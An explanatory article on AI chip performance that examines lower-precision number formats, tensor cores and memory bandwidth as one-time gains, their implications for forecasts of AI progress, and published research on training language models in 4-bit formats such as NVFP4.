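# Lower precision, tensor cores and memory bandwidth as one-time gains in AI hardware

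## What an AI chip does and what makes a gain one-time

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which started out as chips for video games, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which were designed for neural networks.

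The rated speed of AI chips has risen several thousandfold since 2012. NVIDIA's K20X, from that year, could do about 4 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and a current Rubin GPU can do 35 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers, nearly 9,000 times as many. On 32-bit numbers, Rubin is about 33 times as fast as the K20X. Most of the remaining gain came from shorter numbers and from circuits that specialize in multiplying matrices. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, credited smaller transistors with only about 2.5-fold of a 1,000-fold gain over the decade to 2023. Numbers can't keep getting shorter forever, so the future speed of AI hardware depends on how much of each such gain remains and on what could replace it.

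### The arithmetic inside a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number in a list of inputs by a weight (a number that the network acquired in training) and adds up the products. This sum is called a dot product. A whole layer does many dot products on the same inputs, which amounts to multiplying a matrix, or table of numbers, by a list. *bitSMM* (2026) explains that when a batch of inputs is processed together, the list becomes a second matrix. To do these calculations, the chip repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.

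Multiplying a table of B rows and D columns by a table of D rows and F columns gives a table with B × F entries. Each entry takes D multiplications and D − 1 additions, so the full calculation takes about 2 × B × D × F operations. If all three dimensions are 1,000, that is 2 billion operations on 2 million input numbers, and each input number is used in 1,000 multiplications. Doubling all three dimensions multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data only by four. Specialized chips do so well on matrices because they can use each number many times after fetching it once.

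A deep learning model is effectively "a bunch of matrix multiplications", according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 guide *How To Scale Your Model*. *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026) reports that on an ordinary processor, matrix multiplication took 99% of the running time of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A chip that did this part instantly would run that model 100 times as fast, and the remaining 1% would then account for all of the running time.

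### What limits the speed

A chip's area limits how many multipliers it can hold. The machines that print chips can expose at most 858 square millimeters at a time, and the largest AI chips have reached that size, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey of 47 accelerators by the research group Epoch AI. The survey also found no significant change in clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second. More steps per second therefore have to come mostly from smaller circuits or from several pieces of silicon in one package.

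Energy also limits a chip's speed, because all the power the chip draws turns into heat that a cooling system must carry away. A chip that draws 700 watts and spends one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation can do at most 700 trillion operations per second. The energy per operation depends heavily on the length of the numbers. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules. Fetching a 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules.

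A chip's speed on a job also depends on how fast it can move data. How To Scale Your Model estimates the computing time by dividing the job's operations by the chip's operations per second, and the data-moving time by dividing the bytes to be moved by the bytes moved per second. A chip can usually compute and fetch at the same time, so the job takes about as long as the slower of the two. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, does a trillion operations on 16-bit numbers in about one millisecond, and its memory can deliver about 3.4 gigabytes in that time. If a job needs more data than that for each trillion operations, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time.

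### Reading a chip's specifications

Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a chip uses to store and compute with one number. Floating-point formats represent numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats with 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. BF16 is another 16-bit format, with the range of FP32 but fewer significant digits than FP16. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor.

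The most operations per second that a chip can do on paper, in a stated format, is its peak throughput. NVIDIA gives these figures for one Rubin GPU:

| Number format | Peak throughput (quadrillion operations per second) |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.13 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 4 |
| FP8 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4, dense | 35 |
| NVFP4, sparse | 50 |

A dense specification counts the multiplications that the chip does. A sparse one also counts the multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The top and bottom rows describe the same chip, but their speeds differ by a factor of almost 400, so a chip's speed means very little without the format.

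The jump from FP32 to FP16 in the table is about 30-fold, far more than halving the bits could explain, because the 16-bit figure also relies on matrix units. A matrix unit multiplies small matrices in one instruction, while an ordinary arithmetic unit needs a new instruction for every few numbers. NVIDIA calls its version the tensor core. Google's version, used in its TPU, is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbors. In the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025), one of the TPU's designers, says that the grid uses each number it fetches more than 100 times.

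Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move to and from its main memory each second. In most large accelerators, that memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

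Large models do not fit on one chip, so accelerators work in groups and send each other partial results over chip-to-chip links. These links are slower than memory. On Google's TPU v5p, one link carries about 1/25 as much data per second as the memory, according to figures in *How to Think About TPUs*, part of How To Scale Your Model. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work almost as one chip. For Rubin, NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs into such a domain in a single rack.

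Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload reaches, and it is always below 100%. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the practical maximum at 80 to 85% for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 and close to 95% for TPUs. Whole workloads reach less because they include time spent waiting, so a higher peak speeds them up only as far as the rest of the system can keep up. Epoch AI cites a range of 20 to 70% for training, and *Mutable Inference* (2026) measured 19% of peak matrix throughput on a TPU v5e in one case of inference (running a trained model).

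### One-time and repeatable gains

A one-time gain comes from a method that eventually reaches a limit. Chips keep the improvement, but designers cannot use the same method to raise performance indefinitely. A repeatable gain comes from a method that can keep improving successive generations of chips. A one-time gain can still take several generations, as the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers did.

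The distinction owes much to *The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019), which divides the improvement of specialized chips into gains from better transistors and gains from better use of the transistors available. There are only so many ways to lay out a given computation on a given number of transistors, and the gain from finding a good one comes only once. As Fuchs and Wentzlaff put it in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, "Optimization gains are non-recurring". Their clearest example is Bitcoin mining, which computes one fixed function over and over. After a few early improvements, the designs of mining chips hardly changed.

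This argument shows that the gains must end, but not when. Fuchs and Wentzlaff themselves called the space of designs finite but "potentially large", and found that better designs were still improving deep learning chips when they wrote. Repeatable gains can end too. Smaller transistors used to run at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them without using more power per unit of area. Jouppi dates the end of this trend, known as Dennard scaling, to around 2004. So whether a gain is called one-time or repeatable matters less than the answers to three questions about it.

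One sign that a gain is one-time is a floor or ceiling that limits it. A number needs at least one bit, the energy a chip spends on handling instructions cannot fall below zero, and one exposure can print at most 858 square millimeters. Memory bandwidth has no limit as clear as these.

Speed gains multiply, so the room left in each source of gain is best measured as a ratio. Going from 32 bits to 1 bit takes five halvings, and chips that compute in 4 bits have used three of them. If speed rises in proportion as numbers shrink, the remaining two are worth at most another 4-fold. Instruction handling is much nearer its limit. In Dally's figures, it once used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic, and matrix instructions cut that to 16%. Total energy therefore fell from 21 times the energy of the arithmetic to 1.16 times, about an 18-fold gain, and removing the remaining overhead would gain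 only another factor of 1.16. Chips made in a single exposure have no room left to grow in area.

Each halving of precision makes the next one harder because it leaves a model with far coarser numbers. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, four bits 16 and two bits 4. But the early steps also helped the later ones. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which AI developers got a modest benefit from trying shorter formats, and chipmakers then built hardware for those formats that made the benefit much larger. Stacked memory can still gain bandwidth from one generation to the next, but each increase is getting more expensive. According to Ma and Patterson, the cost per unit of bandwidth for one HBM stack rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025 because taller stacks are harder to manufacture.

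### Level and growth rate

A one-time gain changes the level of performance permanently and its growth rate only for a while. Suppose that chips go from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers over eight years, and count this as an 8-fold gain in speed. The yearly factor is the eighth root of 8, about 1.30, so the change adds 30% a year. In the ninth year it adds nothing. The chips remain eight times as fast as they would have been, and the growth is gone. Here is that gain beside one that keeps going at the same rate:

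| Year | One-time gain | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 23 |
| 16 | 8 | 64 |

Up to year 8 the columns are identical, so a trend line fitted to the speeds can't distinguish them. (In practice, new number formats raise speed in jumps, but a line through many chips from several makers smooths the jumps out.) To predict the later difference, an analyst has to know what produced the speed gains.

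In practice, one-time gains combine with other gains, which makes them even harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second have grown about 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Combined with the 30% a year from the example, that makes 56% a year, or 34-fold over eight years. Extending the fitted line gives another 34-fold gain over the next eight years, but if the one-time gain is over and the 20% growth continues, the chips will improve only 4.3-fold.

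Leaving such gains out altogether leads to the opposite mistake, underestimating growth. *Trends in GPU price performance* tracked FP32 speed, and one co-author at first concluded that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought. The co-author later decided that FP32 was the wrong measure because it ignored tensor cores and shorter formats, and that effective growth was probably faster than Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts about every two years.

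One-time gains matter to forecasts of AI progress because many forecasting models treat computing power as the main input and extend its trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given rate of success. They argue that if computing power limits research, the time horizon grows in proportion to it, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. To convert future budgets into operations, they assume that operations per dollar will keep improving at the rate of 2018 to 2025. Tensor cores and shorter numbers spread during those years, and Epoch AI credits the two with about half of the overall improvement in performance since they appeared. To the extent that the assumed rate includes them, the forecast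 assumes that one-time gains will happen again. How much this matters depends on how much improvement is left, and views differ. At one extreme, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers claims that chips have already stopped improving. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how long slower growth in spending would delay progress, and slower hardware improvement would add to that delay.

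## How smaller number formats make chips faster

Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, so more multipliers fit into the same area and power budget. They also let the same memory bandwidth carry more numbers per second. Halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's speed, although multipliers shrink much faster than the numbers do. This is because of the layout of a floating-point number and the circuits around the multiplier.

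### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number consists of a one-bit sign, an exponent that gives its rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa that gives its digits. This is like scientific notation, which uses powers of ten. In both, the leading digit cannot be zero, so in binary it is always 1 and a chip doesn't need to store it. This hidden bit gives every format one more digit than it stores.

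The formula in Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for short formats, is:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

S, E and M are the three fields read as whole numbers, and m is the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a constant subtracted from E so that the exponent can be negative. When E is 0, the 1 in the brackets becomes 0 and the exponent becomes 1 − bias, which lets the format represent zero and a few very small numbers.

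FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, with an exponent bias of 1. Its largest value is 6, given by E = 3 and M = 1 (2² × 1.5). The other positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. Including negative numbers and zero, the 16 codes represent 15 different values, because zero has two codes, one for each sign.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Mantissa length with hidden bit | Length squared |
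|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 4 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Labels such as E4M3 give the number of exponent bits, which set a format's range, and mantissa bits, which set its precision. FP8 comes in two versions because eight bits are too few for both a wide range and high precision. Google faced the same trade-off at 16 bits and gave up precision in its BF16 format. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, explain that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa. BF16 is therefore nearly a drop-in replacement for FP32, while training in FP16 typically requires developers to rescale some numbers to keep them in range.

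### Why multipliers shrink so fast

Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit multiplications, because every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. A hardware multiplier does the same with bits. Two 24-bit mantissas need 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, which the circuit then adds up. The exponents only need an addition, which takes little circuitry. So the area of a multiplier, and roughly its energy, grows with the square of the mantissa length.

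Measured circuits follow this rule fairly well. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, an FP32 multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometers and an FP16 multiplier 1,640. The ratio is 4.7, compared with 4.8 for the squares of their significand widths. Energy falls somewhat less, from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules, or 3.4-fold. According to Wang and Kanwar, a BF16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one. The corresponding ratios of the squares are 1.9 and 9.

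The rule also explains why multiplying BF16 numbers takes less hardware than multiplying FP16 numbers, although both formats have 16 bits. The multiplier's size depends mainly on the length of the mantissa, which is shorter in BF16 because the format uses more of its bits for the exponent.

If a multiplier's area depended only on the square of its significand width, a chip could fit 16 times as many FP4 multipliers as BF16 multipliers into the same area. NVIDIA's Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin, does FP4 arithmetic only four times as fast as BF16.

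### Why the speed usually only doubles

Each multiplication in a dot product comes with an addition, and adders shrink more slowly than multipliers as the number of bits falls. In Dally's figures, integer adders take up 137 square micrometers at 32 bits, 67 at 16 bits and 36 at 8 bits, so halving the bits only about halves the area. Floating-point adders are much larger because they must also compare the exponents and shift one mantissa to line it up with the other before adding, then return the result to standard form.

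The running total also has to keep many digits. A dot product may add thousands of products, and a total with only a few digits would lose the small ones to rounding. Google's TPU v2 and v3 therefore multiplied in BF16 and added in FP32.

Keeping the FP32 adder limits how much area a smaller multiplier saves. By Dally's figures, an FP32 multiplier and an FP32 adder together take up about 11,900 square micrometers. Replacing the multiplier with an FP16 one reduces this to about 5,800. The multiplier becomes 4.7 times smaller, but the pair only about 2 times smaller. Even a multiplier of zero size would leave the adder's 4,184 square micrometers, so the pair could shrink by at most 2.8 times.

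Designers partly avoid this problem by adding several products together before adding their sum to the long total. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) describes a design in which a group of multipliers shares one circuit for standardizing the result, instead of each having its own.

The adders are still the larger part of the arithmetic units. In the test designs in *MIAO* (Wong, Rakela and colleagues, 2026), which combine short inputs with BF16 totals, accumulation (adding up the results) takes more than half of the units' area, and about 65% in one case. *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference* (Zhao, Ao and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the adder width its own design needs, which come to 48 bits for pairs of FP8 (E4M3) numbers and 20 bits for pairs of FP4 numbers. Going from FP8 to FP4 cuts the multiplier's work fourfold but the adder's width only 2.4-fold.

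Wong and colleagues also found a way to save chip area without shortening the inputs. In a grid of multipliers like the TPU's, the running total grows as it passes from row to row, so the early rows can use narrower adders than the late ones. Together with narrower products and a better choice of scales, this cut the area of the arithmetic units by up to 38.7%, with at most 1.6% extra loss on a standard measure of language-model quality. If all the saved area went to more units, a chip could fit about 1.6 times as many. This gain is also limited, because adders can only be made so narrow.

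Data supply also limits the speedup. The wires and small on-chip memories that feed the multipliers carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the length of the numbers doubles how many arrive. A chip with four times as many multipliers would leave half of them idle unless its designers also widened the supply, whereas doubling the multipliers matches it. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle for each of the GPU's cores in FP16 or BF16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4.

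Chipmakers can depart from the pattern by favoring one format. Blackwell Ultra (2025) raised dense NVFP4 speed from 10 to 15 quadrillion operations per second, three times its FP8 speed by NVIDIA's figures. In exchange, it lost speed on 8-bit integers, among other formats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025). On Rubin, the jump comes at FP8, which runs 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) attributes Rubin's faster FP8 and FP4 arithmetic largely to dot products twice as long per instruction, which is a change in the matrix units rather than the number formats.

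### More numbers in the same memory

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The H100 that Dally described had 94 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need two H100s at 16 bits and one at 8 bits.

Halving the bits in each number doubles how many numbers a chip's memory can move per second, even though its speed in bytes stays the same. Rubin's memory moves 19.2 trillion bytes per second, which is 9.6 trillion 16-bit numbers or 38.4 trillion 4-bit numbers. Halving the bits also doubles the arithmetic, so the balance between arithmetic and memory stays the same. This is an advantage over other ways of speeding up arithmetic, such as adding multipliers, which makes a chip need more data per second.

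The matrix units in Google's TPUs multiply in BF16 whatever format the program uses. Wang and Kanwar report that storing more of a program's numbers in BF16 as well made training 4% to 47% faster, or about 14% on average. The arithmetic had not changed, so the gain came from storing and moving less data. It was modest because many steps were not limited by memory speed.

### Sharing a scale across a block

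FP4 cannot represent any value between 0 and 0.5 or above 6. Neural network weights are often far smaller than 0.5, so they would round to zero. A chip therefore has to multiply the numbers by a suitable factor before rounding and undo the multiplication later. Using one factor for a whole matrix would work badly, because scaling a single very large number to fit would shrink all the others toward zero.

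To solve this, small groups of neighboring numbers share a scaling factor, called a block scale. In the MX formats, standardized in 2023 by AMD, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others, each block has 32 numbers and one 8-bit scale. The scale is always a power of two, so applying it only requires adjusting an exponent. MXFP4, the 4-bit MX format, uses 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits per block, or 4.25 bits per number.

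NVFP4 groups values into blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in FP8, which can represent values between the powers of two. A second scale factor, stored in FP32, applies to the whole matrix and keeps the block scales within FP8's range. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the procedure.

For example, a matrix whose largest number is 2,688 has a matrix-wide factor of exactly 1, which can be ignored. If the largest number in a block of 16 is 60, the block scale is 60 divided by the largest FP4 value, 6. The result is 10, which FP8 can store exactly. The chip divides each number in the block by 10, rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value and stores it. Multiplying the stored value by 10 gives the number the chip effectively uses in its computation.

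| Original | Divided by 10 | Rounded to FP4 | Times 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.0 | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| −47 | −4.7 | −4 | −40 | 7 |
| 38 | 3.8 | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| 31 | 3.1 | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| −26 | −2.6 | −3 | −30 | 4 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| −18 | −1.8 | −2 | −20 | 2 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 15 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| −9 | −0.9 | −1 | −10 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| −6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −5 | 1 |
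| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The errors add up to 31, about 10% of the original numbers' total size of 300. The worst error is at −47, whose size after scaling falls in the wide gap between 4 and 6. The largest number comes back exactly here because the scale stores its digits, though in general it comes back with about the precision of FP8. Experiments are needed to tell whether a language model works well enough with errors like these, and the next section covers that question.

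MXFP4 would be a little less accurate on the same numbers. Its scale has to be a power of two, and NVIDIA rounds it up so that the largest number doesn't overflow, which here means 16 instead of 10. The 60 becomes 3.75, rounds to 4 and is decoded as 64. No number in the block rounds to 6, four numbers rather than two round to zero, and the errors add up to 38.

An NVFP4 block holds 16 four-bit numbers and an 8-bit scale, 72 bits in total. That is 4.5 bits per number, so the format takes 3.6 times less memory than FP16 and 1.8 times less than FP8. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* gives about the same figures, 3.5 and 1.8.

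Scales add little to the arithmetic because they stay outside the sum. For two blocks with scales s and t, the dot product is s × t × (the sum of the 16 products of FP4 numbers), so the chip does 16 small multiplications and applies the scales once. Dally described a test chip with 4-bit numbers and a scale for each short list of them, where supporting the scales used 0.8% more energy. Zhao and colleagues tried a scale format with five exponent bits and three mantissa bits. It reduced the loss of model quality by up to 25.3% compared with a simplified NVFP4 and took 0.06% more area. Rubin supports this scale format as well as the older ones.

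### When each format reached hardware

Dally's chart of NVIDIA's chips shows most of the formats up to the H100. Epoch AI's survey adds 4-bit integers, and NVIDIA's later presentations cover the remaining formats.

| Year | NVIDIA chip | New format for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | K20X | none (computes in FP32) |
| 2016 | P100 (Pascal) | FP16 |
| 2017 | V100 (Volta) | none (first tensor cores, in FP16) |
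| 2018 | Quadro RTX 8000 (Turing) | 8-bit and 4-bit integers in tensor cores |
| 2020 | A100 (Ampere) | BF16 and TF32, a 19-bit format |
| 2022 | H100 (Hopper) | FP8 |
| 2024 | Blackwell | FP6 and FP4, with block scales |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | none (faster NVFP4) |
| 2026 | Rubin | none shorter than FP4 |

NVIDIA took eight years to go from FP16 to FP4, and its two chips since Blackwell have not brought a shorter floating-point format. When NVIDIA presented Rubin in August 2026, it described a progression from FP8 through NVFP4 to a new way of skipping zeros, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This last step doesn't shorten the numbers. Two years without a shorter format is weak evidence that formats have stopped getting shorter, though, since six years passed between NVIDIA's first chip with FP16 and its first with FP8.

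Rubin can store weights in fewer than 4 bits. Ibarra and colleagues describe a mode in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, and 512 weights share one table. Counting the table, each weight takes 3.125 bits. The matrix unit looks up the value and then multiplies in FP8, so this mode reduces memory use and traffic, but the arithmetic is no faster than in FP8. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that a model with 2.8 trillion weights would fill about four Rubin GPUs, instead of six in NVFP4. One table for 512 weights fits the numbers less closely than NVFP4's one scale for every 16, so accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the tables.

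NVIDIA labels Rubin's FP8 rating "FP8/FP6" without defining the label. It most likely means that both formats run at the same speed, as they do on Blackwell, where Tirumala and Wong list 8,192 steps per clock cycle for each. The layouts in the MX standard suggest why FP6 would be no faster. Its two versions, E2M3 and E3M2, have mantissas as long as those of the two FP8 versions, but their exponents are two bits shorter. FP6 therefore needs the same multipliers as FP8, and its benefit is that it takes up about a quarter less memory.

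### How far the halving can go

Below 4 bits, number formats can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubled the speed, Rubin's 35 quadrillion dense operations per second would become 140 quadrillion. A 1-bit number can hold only a sign, so multiplying two of them means checking whether the signs match.

Moving from NVFP4 to a 1-bit format would reduce memory use less than fourfold. If 16 numbers still shared an 8-bit scale, the 1-bit format would take 1.5 bits per number, against 4.5 for NVFP4, a threefold saving. Larger blocks would bring the saving closer to fourfold but represent the numbers less accurately.

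Even the fourfold gain in arithmetic depends on the adders, because an FP4 multiplier computes only four one-bit products, which leaves little to cut. In the design where accumulation takes 65% of the area, removing the multipliers would make room for at most 1.5 times as many units. The rest of the gain would have to come from storing totals in fewer bits and from circuits that add more products at once.

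## How few bits a language model can be trained and run with

A chip's speed on 4-bit numbers is useful only if language models still work at that precision. Many developers now run finished models with 4-bit weights, and NVIDIA has trained models with up to about 30 billion weights mostly in 4 bits, with a small loss in quality. Shrinking only the weights further, to 1 or 2 bits, sometimes brings a net benefit. When developers shrink all the numbers that go into the multiplications below 4 bits, the drawbacks have so far outweighed the savings.

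### Why training needs more bits than running

Running a model takes one forward pass through its layers. Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to a shorter format, changes every product a little. But each dot product adds up thousands of products, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The weights also stay fixed, so the errors do not build up in the model.

Training repeats a longer cycle. After the forward pass, the program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A backward pass through the layers then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A 4-bit training run that NVIDIA published in 2025 used about 6 million tokens per cycle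 and 10 trillion in total, so it repeated the cycle roughly 1.7 million times. Each cycle starts from the weights the previous one left, so errors in the gradients accumulate.

How fast rounding errors accumulate depends on the rounding method. Suppose one gradient is 0.2 in every cycle and the nearest values in the format are 0 and 0.5. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0 every time, so after 10,000 cycles the rounded gradients add up to 0 instead of 2,000. Stochastic rounding picks 0.5 with a probability of 40% and 0 with a probability of 60%, which averages out to 0.2, so its total will typically be within about 25 of 2,000. The total error grows in proportion to the number of cycles when the rounding error is consistent, but only with the square root of that number when it is random.

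Stochastic rounding makes each result less accurate, though, and in the forward pass this does more harm than good. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA tried it on different parts of a model with 1.2 billion weights. Training was stable when they applied it only to the gradients. Applying it to the weights or the activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) made training diverge, meaning that the loss stopped falling and shot up.

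The stored weights cannot be 4-bit numbers during training, because the change from one training step is usually far smaller than the gap between neighboring 4-bit values and would be lost to rounding. NVIDIA therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and rounds a copy to 4 bits for each multiplication. "4-bit training" means that most matrix multiplications take 4-bit inputs.

### From 16 bits to 8

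The first step down from FP32 was mixed-precision training, which uses FP16 or BF16 for the multiplications and FP32 for the sums and the master weights. Mixed-precision training was still the norm for the largest models in 2024. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 models as an example of training in BF16.

Researchers proposed FP8 formats for deep learning in 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, a large model from late 2024. In September 2025, NVIDIA described FP8 training as widely adopted.

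*Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) compared FP4 and BF16 training on models with 1.3, 7 and 13 billion weights and found nearly equal losses and test scores. But each model trained on only 100 billion tokens, and later work showed that some failures appear only after more training than that.

### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA's 2025 study went 100 times as far. It trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, the 4-bit format with one scale for every 16 numbers, and a twin in FP8 with DeepSeek's method. The loss of the NVFP4 model stayed within 1% of its twin's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end, when the program makes ever smaller changes to the weights. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the scores were 62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8. The averages by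 subject were also close:

| Tests | FP8 (%) | NVFP4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Math | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains the lower code score. Both models ran in BF16 during the tests, so the table shows how well 4-bit training works but not how well the model would run in 4 bits.

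With plain rounding to NVFP4, NVIDIA's models diverged early in training. Stable training required four measures together, including stochastic rounding of the gradients.

Another measure deals with outliers, the very large numbers that push the rest of their block toward zero. NVIDIA spreads an outlier out by multiplying the numbers by a Hadamard matrix, a square table whose entries differ only in sign. A 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, for example, turns 8, 1, 0 and −1 into 4, 4, 5 and 3, which share a scale much better. Applying the same matrix to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the product unchanged, apart from rounding, because the two effects cancel. NVIDIA also flips some of the signs at random so that no regular pattern in the data lines up with the matrix.

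The backward pass uses the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so a weight can end up in a block with different neighbors, get a different scale and round to a different value. The gradients are then computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. NVIDIA solved this problem by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so each weight rounds to the same value in both passes.

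Finally, NVIDIA left the most sensitive layers in BF16. In the 12-billion-weight model, these were the first two and last eight of 62 blocks of layers, which held 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix). The attention calculation, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, also stayed in higher precision. Removing any of the four measures partway through training made the loss worse.

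The remaining gap came mostly from the forward pass. When NVIDIA switched the forward pass to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the final phase began, the gap shrank from 1.5% to 0.5%. The switch moved only about 6% of the run's total computation to higher precision.

#### The October 2026 comparison

Several groups have proposed other recipes for training in 4 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared these recipes on two models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, using the same software and the same kind of GPU. One was an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, all of which work on every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion work on any one token because each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The longest runs covered 1 trillion tokens.

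Agrusa and colleagues started from NVIDIA's 2025 recipe and changed one thing at a time. They went back to one scale per row of 16 weights and, for the backward pass, rounded the already rounded weights a second time, which keeps the two versions close. They applied larger Hadamard matrices, with fresh random signs, to both multiplications of the backward pass. For the gradients, they replaced stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which is also right on average but makes smaller errors. For the other numbers, the program chose between two scales for each block. Every change lowered the loss, and they named the combination Mosaic.

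With the last 15% of layers in BF16, Mosaic came closest to BF16 training on both models:

| Model | Loss above BF16, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | Loss above BF16, Mosaic | Difference between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | about 1.4% | under 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | about 1.2% | under 0.81% | 0.06% |

The improvement is several times larger than the differences between repeated runs, so it is not chance, but it barely showed in the test scores. Of twelve comparisons between the two recipes, only two showed a difference larger than the noise, and both favored Mosaic. Agrusa and colleagues did not report the BF16 models' scores on these tests, so it is unclear whether a loss gap of about 1% makes a model noticeably worse.

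The 8-billion-weight model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was trained in 4 bits. Earlier work had briefly trained small models with a close variant of the recipe and no layers in higher precision, which made the extra precision look unnecessary. On the larger model, better rounding could not replace the extra precision.

Short tests also ranked the recipes wrongly. Weaker recipes often looked better than the strongest one at first, and the order settled only well past 150 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues concluded that short runs can catch a catastrophic failure but cannot show which recipe will keep its accuracy at scale. Most of the evidence on very short formats therefore warrants caution, because it comes from small models and short runs. So does their own study, whose run of 1 trillion tokens was a tenth as long as NVIDIA's from 2025.

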